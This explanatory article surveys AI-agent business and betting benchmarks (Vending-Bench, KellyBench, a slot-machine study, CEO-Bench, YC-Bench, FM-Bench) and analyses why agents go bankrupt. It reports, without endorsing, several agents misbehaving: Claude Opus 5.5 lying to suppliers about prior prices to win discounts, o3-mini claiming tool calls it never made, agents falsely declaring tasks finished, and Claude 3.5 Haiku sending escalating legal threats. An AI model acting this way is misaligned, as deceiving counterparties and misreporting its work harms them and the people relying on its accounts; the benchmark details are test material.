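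Other models failed in much the same way. In its worst run, o3-mini also assumed that goods in transit had arrived. Later it began writing that it was using a tool without calling it, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily threats of legal action, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second.

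The original error was small in all these runs, and an agent could have repaired it by looking in the storage again. Wang and colleagues' model of clean, contaminated and failed runs describes this well, because in it the runs differ less in how often an agent goes wrong than in how often it recovers. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did in one run. It declared its business a failure early on and produced little of use for hundreds of messages. Then it noticed that a delivery email carried a later date than its failed attempt to stock the machine, had the machine stocked and started selling.

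### Whether a full memory was to blame

The 30,000-token limit seems to explain little about when the agents stopped selling, even though an agent can no longer see its early messages once the record is longer than that, and models tend to do worse as their input gets longer. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, averaged over its runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full on day 51, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

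That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. The model's mean and minimum scores are also identical, which suggests that its figures come from a single run. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.81, but even that would not show that a full memory causes collapse. An agent that writes a lot each day will both fill its memory and reach the 2,000-message limit early in the simulated year.

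The individual cases are more persuasive. The two best models carried on for 34 and 51 days after their memory filled, when their input was no longer growing. The memory limit was also far below the 100,000 tokens or more that all these models could accept. So long input cannot be the whole explanation. The loss of old information is harder to rule out as a cause, since three of the Gemini models stopped selling within a week of filling their memory.

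When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini agents a memory of 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens, the agents with more memory did worse. Those with less memory did not use the note-saving tools more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its scratchpad but never read them, although writing them may have helped its reasoning. The human used the same scratchpad for details that are easy to forget but important to keep, such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

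### What the second version changed

A run of Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. A typical run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. The fee is still $2 a day, or $730 for the year, and an agent that does nothing will now always go bankrupt before the year ends.

The simulated conditions are also harsher, partly because Andon Labs had meanwhile put agents in charge of real vending machines and seen what went wrong. Some suppliers quote absurd prices, or offer one thing and deliver another. Even honest suppliers start high and expect the agent to bargain. Deliveries can be late, and a supplier that has been reliable for months can go out of business, so the agent needs an alternative. Customers can demand refunds at any time.

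In return, the agent gets better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. The summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* says that the instructions give the agent a memory of 69,000 tokens, which the harness trims automatically, and charge it $100 for every million tokens it writes. Andon Labs puts an average run at 60 to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at that price, so the count probably includes text the model only reads. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 did best at high rather than maximum reasoning effort. The charge may be one reason, since it makes thinking a business expense.

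### Scoring by net worth and scoring by cash

The original score was the sum of the agent's cash, the cash still in the machine and the wholesale value of the unsold goods. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the bank balance at the end of the year, and the agent's instructions state that "unrealized potential profits do not count".

Under the first rule, an agent that spends $100 on soda keeps the same score, even if nobody ever buys the soda. Under the second rule, the soda adds nothing to the score until a customer pays for it. If the customer pays in cash, the money doesn't count until the agent has it collected from the machine.

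The rule of Vending-Bench 2 would have changed the 2025 results a great deal. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not the run with the highest net worth. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of restocking it from storage. That run's net worth was at least the model's average of $2,218, so more than three quarters of it was in unsold goods or uncollected cash. Because it ended with no more than $500 in cash, it would have counted as making no profit under the Vending-Bench 2 rule.

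Net worth is closer to how an owner would value a business that will continue, but an agent can inflate it by piling up unsold stock. Final cash is much harder to inflate, but it gives no value to stock left on the last day. A sensible agent scored on final cash should therefore stop reordering some weeks before the end, just as the better managers in FM-Bench cut back on slow investments before their last season.

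The leaderboard ranks models by their average balance over several runs. Andon Labs' page also offers the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as average log wealth. A model that made large profits in four runs and went broke in the fifth could rank high by the ordinary average but low by the geometric mean.

### The leaderboard in autumn 2026

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in the same month as the test, averaged $5,478. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 by early August 2026. GPT-6 Astra took first place in September with $15,515, nearly three times Gemini 3 Pro's balance. The table gives the eight highest averages at the end of that month. Three of the models were new, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives their averages over six runs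 but not how much the runs varied.

| Model | Mean final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Some of these rankings mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5's $245 lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is a small fraction of either model's spread. Newer models also don't always earn more, since Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came only twelfth, partly because it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

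Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn far more, about $63,000 a year. GPT-6 Astra's profit was about a quarter of that, or $41 a day compared with about $170. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, concludes that even the top models capture only a small fraction of what a skilled human could earn. But the $63,000 is an estimate, not a result achieved by a human player, and it depends on Andon Labs' assumptions about how cheaply a player could buy and how much they could sell. It is good evidence that models can still improve on the test, but much weaker evidence about how people would do, since a person might also lose weeks to dishonest suppliers.

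Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models and found that the best balance has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, a model would reach $63,000 in a little under five years. But a straight line may be a poor guide, because finding one better supplier could raise an agent's profit on every later sale.

### From staying coherent to buying well

In 2025 a model's average balance depended mostly on how many of its runs collapsed. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, had one good run and four that failed within days. The 2026 results look different. For the ten best models on Andon Labs' September page, the published spread was between 5% and 19% of the average balance. If even one of a model's five runs had ended with nothing, its spread would have been at least 22% of the average if Andon Labs reports standard errors, and at least 50% if it reports standard deviations.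 So none of these models had a run that collapsed in the first weeks. A run in which the agent stopped working in, say, November might not show up in the spread, because the agent would have kept most of what it had earned.

Andon Labs says that the top models all use their tools at a steady rate throughout the year and get their products at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Since all the leading models now seem to keep working steadily for the whole year, the prices they get are the more likely reason for the differences between them.

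The published extracts from the runs partly support this. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda. It falsely told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. For the imaginary soda that sells six cans a day at $2, that reduction would raise the daily profit by 54%, from $3.90 to $6.00, and the saving would continue for as long as the deal lasted. Raising the price to $2.40 instead would increase the profit only to $4.41, because customers would buy fewer cans.

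The extracts also show agents acting coherently late in the year. On day 200 of another run, Claude Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices it claimed its previous distributor had charged, each about a fifth lower than what it had actually paid. On day 303, Grok 4.7 was still playing one wholesaler off against another. In the 2025 runs, the longest-lasting agent reached only day 222.

But Andon Labs chose these extracts to document deception, so they do not show what each model paid on average. They also fit poorly with the idea that the hardest bargainer wins. Claude Opus 5.5 used every bargaining tactic, honest or dishonest, and still earned less than GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied. A proper test would compare the models' purchase prices, sales and refunds over whole runs. If good buying explains the ranking, GPT-6 Astra should have the lowest cost per item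 or sell much more than the others.

Models lower on the leaderboard can still come close to running out of money. Grok 4.3 started the year with $500 and ended it with an average of $35.

The vending machine also tests choice of stake size much less than the coin game does, because the stakes can't keep growing with the winnings. One machine has limited slots and customers, so an agent with $10,000 can't usefully spend much more on soda than an agent with $2,000. Choosing how much to risk matters most in the first weeks, when one bad order can use up much of the $500. After that, an agent can keep most of its money in cash for the rest of the year and lose very little by doing so.

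## Ruin through oversized bets: the football betting test

Football betting tests an agent's choice of stake much more severely than running a vending machine does, because the agent can put all its winnings into larger bets or lose everything on one match. KellyBench, which the London company General Reasoning released in April 2026, simulates the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, England's top division. The agent starts with £220 and must grow its bankroll as much as possible over the long run.

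### Betting through a season

The season has 120 matchdays. On each one, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The simulation then settles the bets against the real results and gives the agent new statistics on the matches and players. The agent also has a computer without internet access, where it can write forecasting programs and study match results going back to 1993. A run takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and Grady and colleagues put the cost of one run with a model like GPT-5.4 at about $2,000.

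The odds are in decimal form, so a winning bet at 8.0 returns £8 for every £1 staked, including the stake. For the opening match, Burnley against Manchester City, the odds were 8.0 for a Burnley win, 5.5 for a draw and 1.33 for a City win. Dividing 1 by each number gives implied probabilities of 12.5%, 18.2% and 75.2%, which add up to 105.9%. The excess over 100% is the bookmaker's margin, which is about 5.3% across the whole test. An agent that forecasts no better than the bookmaker therefore loses on average about 5% of what it stakes.

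The share of its bankroll an agent loses depends on the size of its stakes. Suppose an agent with no edge makes 115 bets in a season, GPT-5.4's average, at odds of 1.90 and each with a 50% chance of winning. The Kelly stake for every one of these bets is zero. If the agent stakes 1% of its bankroll each time, it typically loses 6% of its money over the season. The typical loss rises to 34% with 5% stakes and 96% with 20% stakes.

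Agents must place at least one bet per matchday, because Grady and colleagues wanted them to work on their forecasts instead of sitting out the season. The bet can be as small as a penny. Losing a penny on every matchday would cost £1.20, or about 0.5% of the starting bankroll, and every model lost more than that on average.

### The results of spring 2026

Grady and colleagues gave five models five runs each.

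| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 would therefore all average minus infinity on the test's own log-wealth scale, so the mean return is more useful for comparing them.

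The table leaves out some of the worst performers. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that the first release covered eight systems. Each had three runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, according to El Cronista's *Los modelos de IA pierden hasta la camisa*. When Grady and colleagues raised the number of runs to five, GPT-5.4 moved ahead, although the difference is not statistically significant. They also dropped three models, mainly because these could not reliably finish the season. Grok 4.20 had gone bankrupt in one run and declared the season over too early in the other two. Arcee's Trinity had placed no bets in two of its three runs.

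All these models date from early 2026 and are older than those that led the vending-machine leaderboard that September, so newer agents may well bet better.

### How six runs lost everything

Many of the losses began with an edge that did not exist. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a forecasting program that gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. At odds of 8.0, that implied an expected profit of about £2.21 for every £1 staked. The Kelly formula then recommends staking

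(7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7 = 31.5%

of the bankroll, or £69. The agent used quarter Kelly and staked £17. It added £11 in smaller bets on a draw and on fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, and the agent had lost 13% of its money on the first match.

Quarter Kelly reduced the loss, but if the bookmakers' odds were about right, the correct stake on Burnley was zero. Fractional Kelly protects a bettor who somewhat overestimates a real edge, but it protects much less when the bettor keeps seeing large edges that don't exist, because a quarter of a very large stake is still large. The GLM-5 run that went bankrupt also used quarter Kelly stakes, and it lasted until matchday 76.

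The three Gemini 3.1 Pro runs that went bankrupt failed for different reasons. One placed 13 bets at once on the second matchday and never recovered. The bets averaged about 3% of the bankroll each, but together they put 38% of it at risk. The standard Kelly formula assumes that each bet is settled before the next is placed, so an agent that bets on several matches at once also needs a limit on the total amount at risk.

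In another of these runs, the agent deliberately relaxed its rule for choosing bets until it was accepting some on which it expected to lose 10% on average. After going broke, it checked the fixtures and its empty bankroll in an endless loop.

The last of the three agents staked a flat £10 every time. That is less than 5% of £220, but the share rises as the money runs out and reaches half when £20 is left. The gambler's ruin formula shows that a bettor with no edge who keeps staking a fixed sum will eventually go broke. The agent had written code for Kelly stakes but never ran it. It described its bankruptcy as having "successfully met the system's objective".

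Kimi K2.5 lost all its money in two runs. In one, it dropped its minimum probability for a bet, which allowed bets with less than a 30% chance of winning. At the end of that run, it overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked all its remaining money on one bet. The other run ended with an accident.

Grady and colleagues found that in nine of the 25 runs, the agent had no principled method of setting stakes when it bet. In seven, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never called it when betting. A run could have both faults, so these figures can't be added together.

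An agent can survive without the Kelly formula. GPT-5.4 mostly staked a fixed percentage of its bankroll, between 4% and 8%, and none of its runs went bankrupt. This rule ignores the odds and the size of the edge, but it shrinks the stake after every loss. A limit on stakes can also limit the damage from a very large forecasting error. In Claude Opus 4.6's most profitable run, a programming mistake leaked the answers into the agent's test of its strategy on past seasons, and the strategy appeared to return 9,858%. The agent still kept to quarter Kelly, never staked more than 8% of its bankroll, and finished the season with a profit of 21.5%.

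### Knowing the formula and using it

Kimi K2.5 went bankrupt by accident. It had written a correct function for quarter Kelly stakes but failed to connect it to its betting. It then produced about 50 broken tool calls in a row because of a formatting error. One of them happened to be a valid bet, which put £251 on the match between Burnley and Luton. The agent had about £256 at the time, more than it started with, so the bet used 98% of its money.

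To benefit from the Kelly formula over a season, an agent has to write it into a program, run the program with the right numbers, pass the result to the betting tool and check that it placed the bet it intended. It has to do this every matchday, and an error at any step can make the other steps useless. In 13 of the 25 runs, agents failed to call the betting tools correctly.

Some of these faults were hard to notice from the results. In its profitable run, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated its Kelly stakes as if its balance were always £200. Its stakes could not grow with its winnings, and they would have been too large after heavy losses. The run still made 33.7%, so a good return did not mean that the agent was following its plan.

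Other agents found their mistakes but did not fix them. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own strategy. It correctly identified that it assumed a draw in 25% of matches regardless of the teams, and that it overestimated home advantage. It had noticed, for example, that home teams it gave a 40% chance of winning were winning only about 30% of the time. It changed neither assumption. Grady and colleagues describe a general gap between knowing what to do and doing it, in which agents did not check that their code matched their plans, did not notice when their bets departed from those plans, or did not act on their own diagnoses.

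The test's instructions may have contributed to this. An agent that already knows some of the season's results could win by betting on them, so the instructions require it to follow a rule-based strategy and threaten to confiscate its bankroll if it bets on intuition. In several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its program was wrong about promoted teams but followed it anyway, reasoning that it was supposed to follow its model. This apparent poor judgement may partly be obedience. The instructions do not fully excuse it, though, because the agent was free to change its strategy's rules, as one GLM-5 agent did by adding a rule never to bet on Luton.

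The instructions also cannot explain why agents in eight runs declared their task complete while the season was still going on. One Kimi K2.5 agent wrote six final summaries and spent about 18 matchdays acting as if the season had ended. Another announced 39 times that it had finished, while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that closed its vending business had made a similar mistake a year earlier.

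### Failing to adapt

Football teams change during a season and between seasons, so a forecasting program built in August becomes less reliable unless the agent updates it. The three promoted teams were the hardest to forecast. Luton had no Premier League matches in the data, because the club had last played in the top division in 1992. Burnley and Sheffield United had played there more recently, but promoted clubs usually change many of their players.

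In 22 of the 25 runs, the agents had no general way of handling promoted teams. One Kimi K2.5 agent used Sheffield United's record from all its seasons since 1993 and calculated an edge of 233% on the team, which was bottom of the league. The GLM-5 agent that refused to bet on Luton had correctly worked out that the apparent edge came from missing data, but it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United. A GPT-5.4 agent avoided the problem by building a program that ignored the names of unrecognised teams and relied on the bookmakers' odds for them.

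Grady and colleagues are inconsistent about how many runs had an agent that never refitted its statistical model to new results. Their table of failures lists seven such runs, but they write in the text that this happened in most runs.

A few agents made larger changes. After its £28 loss on the opening day, the Claude Opus 4.6 agent found that its program relied too heavily on the general advantage of home teams. It built a new program that kept its forecasts closer to the bookmakers' odds, and its bankroll recovered from £135 to £219. Another Claude Opus 4.6 agent cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly stake after a series of losses. One GPT-5.4 agent found that it could not beat the bookmakers and bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays.

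Runs that adapted fully lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for those that adapted partly and 70.0% for static ones. This comparison cannot prove that adapting reduced the losses.

Much of the difference between adaptive and static runs may come from the models themselves. All five GPT-5.4 runs changed their strategy during the season, whereas Grady and colleagues list no adaptation in their summary of Kimi K2.5. Comparing the two groups therefore largely means comparing GPT-5.4 with Kimi K2.5, which also differed in their forecasts, their stakes and how reliably they used the tools.

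Comparing runs of the same model removes this problem, but the results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.6's most profitable run never adapted. GPT-5.4's worst run did adapt, tracking four betting rules and switching to whichever had earned the most so far. With so few bets, the leading rule may just have been the luckiest. Adapting may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, since the only one of its runs that refitted its program made 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But that run also used small stakes, so the refitting may not explain the difference.

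Ruin can also be a cause of low adaptation rather than a result of it, because an agent that goes broke early has fewer matchdays left on which to adapt. And some of what counted as adapting was just betting less, which reduces the losses of any agent without an edge, even if it has learned nothing about football. A proper experiment would use one model with one staking rule and choose at random which runs refit their forecasts after each matchday.

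### Slot machines and the choice of stake

In KellyBench, a bad forecast and a bad stake often occur together. A slot machine removes forecasting, because studying the machine cannot improve a player's odds. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave four models $100 each and let them choose each round whether to bet or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a player lost 10% of each stake on average, and the best policy was to stop before the first bet.

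In half the games the stake was fixed at $10, and in the other half the model could choose any stake from $5 to $100. The researchers also added up to five elements to a basic prompt: an instruction to set itself a goal, an instruction to maximise its rewards, a hint at hidden patterns, a description of the payout, and the probability of losing. Each model played 50 games for each of the 32 combinations of elements with each type of stake, for a total of 3,200 games.

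| Model | Bankrupt, fixed stake | Bankrupt, chosen stake | Mean rounds, fixed stake | Mean rounds, chosen stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |

The newest of these models came out in 2025, and all four were small or fast versions sold as cheaper alternatives to their makers' best models. The results are therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

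Part of the difference between the two conditions arises because being able to choose the stake makes ruin much easier to reach. A player with $100 and a fixed $10 stake can't go broke in fewer than ten rounds, and the models usually stopped well before that. A player who stakes all $100 at once has a 70% chance of going broke on the first bet. So the table alone does not prove that being able to choose the stake made the models more reckless. The current version of the paper includes a control that matches the maximum stake, and Lee and colleagues report that being able to choose the stake still increased risk.

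Models also bet more and went bankrupt more often when the prompt told them to set a goal or maximise their rewards, especially when they could choose their stake. Telling them that they would lose 70% of the time made them slightly more cautious. In tests like KellyBench and the simulated shop, models are also told to make as much money as possible, so some of the risk-taking that an evaluator observes may come from the wording of the task.

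Lee and colleagues also found that bankruptcies rose almost linearly with the number of elements in the prompt (correlation 0.991), and concluded that complex prompts lead to irrational betting. A simpler explanation is that three of the five elements strongly increased risk by themselves, and prompts with more elements contain more of these three on average. Bankruptcies would therefore rise steadily with the number of elements even if complexity had no effect of its own.

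The evidence that models chase their losses, betting more to win back what they have lost, is also mixed. In the original experiments, models raised their stakes more often after wins than after losses. They did so 14.5% of the time after one win and 22% after five in a row, but only 7% to 10% after losing streaks. The current version reports that models stake a larger share of their balance after a loss. Some of that increase is automatic, because a $10 stake is 10% of $100 but 11% of the remaining $90. In the same way, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flat £10 bets became more dangerous as its balance fell, without the agent deciding to take more risk.

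Lee and colleagues looked for a cause inside two models with publicly available weights, Gemma and LLaMA. They compared each model's internal activity before unusually bold bets with its activity before unusually cautious ones, after allowing for the balance and the number of rounds played. Adding the difference to a model's activity made the model stake a larger share of its money. Removing it reduced the share by about four percentage points in Gemma and five in LLaMA. They also found a separate pattern that partly predicted how aggressively the model would bet, but adding that pattern did not change the stake.

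If larger agents work the same way, this could help explain why an agent that recognises a risk may still bet too much, since the activity that reflects the risk need not be what sets the stake. This is a guess, because the experiment involved two fairly small models playing simple games, and many of the failures in KellyBench had more ordinary causes, such as code that the agent never ran.

The word "addiction" is too strong for these experiments. Lee and colleagues chose it because some of the models' behaviour, such as chasing losses, resembles the clinical signs of a gambling disorder, and they say that "addiction-like" does not imply craving or withdrawal. But a gambling disorder also develops over time and persists from one occasion to the next. The models had no memory of earlier games, so they could not develop a habit from one game to the next. The paper's "irrationality index" combines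 the average share of the balance staked, how often the model stakes half or more, and how often it raises its stake after a loss, so it doesn't measure addiction either. The index correlates strongly with bankruptcy, which is to be expected because it is largely based on how much the player bets.

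## Bankruptcy in simulated and real companies: commitments that outrun cash

An agent can also go broke without betting on anything. The simulated shop, for example, can go bankrupt if the agent buys stock that starts bringing in cash too late. Salaries and other continuing costs add to the danger because a company has to pay them even when no money is coming in.

### A profitable company with no money

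Suppose a company starts with $60,000. Each team of workers costs $10,000 a month and does $12,500 worth of work a month, which clients pay for two months later. The company hires a new team every month, starting with the first, and can't dismiss anyone.

| Month | Teams | Wages paid | Cash received | Cash at month end | Total profit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
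| 2 | 2 | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| 3 | 3 | $30,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $15,000 |
| 4 | 4 | $40,000 | $25,000 | −$2,500 | $25,000 |

By the end of the fourth month, the company has earned a profit of $25,000 and its clients owe it $87,500, but it can't pay its staff. This shortfall doesn't depend on luck. If the company had stopped at three teams, its cash would have fallen to $7,500 and then risen by $7,500 every month. It could even have afforded the fourth team if it had hired that team one month later and then stopped hiring, although its cash would have dropped to $2,500.

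Each new team costs $20,000 before its first payment arrives, so adding a team that will be profitable can still bankrupt the company. An agent running the company therefore has to forecast the bank balance at least two months ahead.

### CEO-Bench: a million dollars and no customers

CEO-Bench, which Chen and colleagues at Princeton released in June 2026 and later revised to include newer models, puts an agent in a similar position for 500 simulated days. The agent runs a company that sells software subscriptions, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for setting prices, advertising, improving the product, buying server capacity and negotiating with business customers, and it can search a database of the company's records. It can take any number of actions each week. At the start of the next week, the harness deletes the record of those actions and keeps only the instructions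 and a memory file that the agent writes.

The company pays for servers, support, development and advertising every day, but subscribers pay only on their billing days. Research projects improve the product only after an uncertain delay. Growth also raises costs, because more customers use more computing power, and overloaded servers drive customers away. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, so a company that stops improving its product will gradually lose customers.

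In the most successful run, Claude Fable 5's cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30, but the agent finished with $12.6 million. An agent therefore can't tell from a falling balance in the first month whether it is investing well or heading for bankruptcy.

In the revised results, 25 of 48 runs, three for each of 16 models, ended in bankruptcy. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Bankrupt runs | Best final cash | Mean days survived |
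|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12.6 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11.3 million | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2.4 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,000 | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | $44,000 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,000 | 401 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | none | 136 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | none | 36 |

Only Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with, and each had at least one bankrupt run. Three other models never went bankrupt, but they lost most of their money, and some of that may reflect passive play. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, yet none of its runs ended with more than $33,000, a drawdown of over 99%. All runs used the same random seed, so large differences in outcome between runs of the same model were probably due mainly to the agent's own decisions.

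Chen and colleagues also asked the agents every week to predict their cash balance four weeks ahead. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which went bankrupt in every run. This suggests that the weaker agents did not foresee the shortage. But the comparison covers only five models, which also differ in many other abilities.

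A company can stop earning without going bankrupt. In its best run, Opus 4.8 attracted more customers than Fable 5, then lost them all around the middle of the simulation. On day 231, the agent analysed a week of renewals and found that about 13,700 of 16,000 customers had cancelled. According to Chen and colleagues, it had moved from growing the business to harvesting it, and became more passive once it had built up cash reserves. It kept $2.4 million but had no subscription income for much of the simulation.

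Losing every customer isn't always a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol also ended up with no customers, but it ran its customer base down gradually until day 420, when only 80 days were left to earn anything from them. It finished with nearly five times as much money as Opus 4.8.

### The program that beat every agent

No agent did as well as a simple program that doesn't use a language model, which finished with $15.8 million. The program sells three plans, at fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 a month, and targets a single group of customers. It spends $6,200 a day on development, nearly all of it on improvements for that group, and $750 a day on advertising from day 20. It changes server capacity by at most one level a week and stops all optional spending if its cash falls to $100,000.

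The program's cash limit probably never took effect, since a limit of $300,000 gave exactly the same result. The program more likely survived because it spent steadily. It spent about $7,000 a day, not counting servers, and at that rate $1 million would last more than four months without any income. Grok 4.20 lost $1 million in 36 days on average, or roughly $28,000 a day.

The program also had advantages that the agents lacked. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same seed as the agents and reported the best one. The program had information about which advertising channel worked best for its customers, while the agents had to work this out from sales records.

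### YC-Bench: a payroll that only rises

An agent in CEO-Bench can cut most of its costs when money runs short, but *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a payroll it can't cut. The agent runs a startup for one simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees, whom it can't dismiss. It earns money by accepting tasks from clients and assigning employees to them, and each completed task raises the salary of everyone who worked on it by 1%.

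Under the default settings, the eight salaries add up to about $47,000 a month on average, so the starting money covers roughly four months. The company has to complete seven or eight tasks a month to pay its staff, because the average task pays about $6,300 at first. If all eight employees work on every task, the payroll doubles after 70 to 100 tasks, depending on whether the raises compound. The company can stay ahead because employees become more productive with practice, and a better reputation brings better-paid work.

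An agent can fail quickly by taking on too many tasks at once. A typical task requires 800 units of work and is due seven days after the agent accepts it. Eight average employees can finish it in about two and a half working days. If the agent accepts seven such tasks one after another, it finishes them all on time in 17 or 18 working days and earns about $44,000. If it accepts all seven on the same day and divides the staff equally among them, every task takes 17 or 18 days and misses its deadline. The company then earns nothing and pays about $15,500 in fines, because the fine for a late task is 35% of its advertised reward. The agents' instructions mention the damage to the company's reputation but not the fine.

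About a third of the clients are hostile. Once the agent accepts a task from one of them, the simulation at least triples the work required. A typical task then takes the whole staff more than seven working days, so it will almost certainly be late. Hostile clients offer competitive rewards, and the agent can identify them only by noticing that their tasks keep failing. It also has to record this in its scratchpad, because the harness otherwise keeps only the last 20 turns.

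He et al. tested 12 models in three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 more than $1 million. Only these three models consistently finished above $200,000. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy, and eight of the 12 models went bankrupt at least once.

The three best models accepted hostile clients' tasks about a quarter as often as the next best model. He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to models failing to detect these clients. But 47% of 14 bankruptcies is 6.6, which is not a whole number, so the figure may be a share of failed tasks, which they also sort by cause.

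Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the clearest case of taking on too much. On turn 7 of one run, it wrote a correct formula for checking whether a task was feasible and a rule to do one task at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It averaged seven tasks at once and peaked at 16. It also stopped updating its notes, which still showed a balance of $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. Two of the model's three runs ended in bankruptcy.

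The instructions are partly responsible, because they tell agents to run several tasks at the same time when possible. But the other 11 models had the same instructions and averaged between 1 and 2.5 tasks at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never used its scratchpad, went bankrupt twice even though it rarely had more than one task in progress.

Gemini 3 Flash avoided bankruptcy in all three runs with a very crude routine. Every turn it accepted a task, assigned all eight employees to it and moved the clock forward. It accepted 12 tasks from hostile clients and failed every one, but it completed enough of the others to finish with an average of $394,000.

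### Why the same models survived in FM-Bench

FM-Bench, a football management test from August 2026, gave almost the opposite result. An agent makes decisions about players, contracts, facilities and wages at 340 to 400 points during a full run. Wang and colleagues tested 15 models three times each against clubs controlled by a script, and every run lasted the full 20 years.

Simple programs did much worse. Wang and colleagues tested one that followed sensible management rules, one that never acted and one that acted at random. Seven of the programs' nine runs ended early, as did four of the six runs by people who had never played before.

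Eleven of the 15 FM-Bench models also appear in the CEO-Bench results, where 15 of their 33 runs ended in bankruptcy. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt in all their CEO-Bench runs but completed all their FM-Bench runs. The design of the tests probably explains the difference, since the choice of models can't.

The most obvious difference is that FM-Bench lets a fired or insolvent manager restart up to three times, and deducts a fifth of the score each time. A model can therefore complete 20 years even if its club ran out of money. Wang and colleagues mention one model that became insolvent because its club's wages exceeded its revenue, and another that was fired in every run.

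A second version of FM-Bench shows how much restarts can matter. Wang and colleagues put all 15 models and the rule-following program in one league, where they competed for the same players. Two models used up their restarts and dropped out, and three others needed one or two restarts to finish. Under a rule like CEO-Bench's, which ends the run at the first failure, all five would have dropped out. The league was run only once, so the exact number is not reliable.

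Competition also seems to make ruin more likely. Chen and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of the competitor in CEO-Bench while keeping Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Weakening the competitor generally made the task easier, and removing it made the task much easier.

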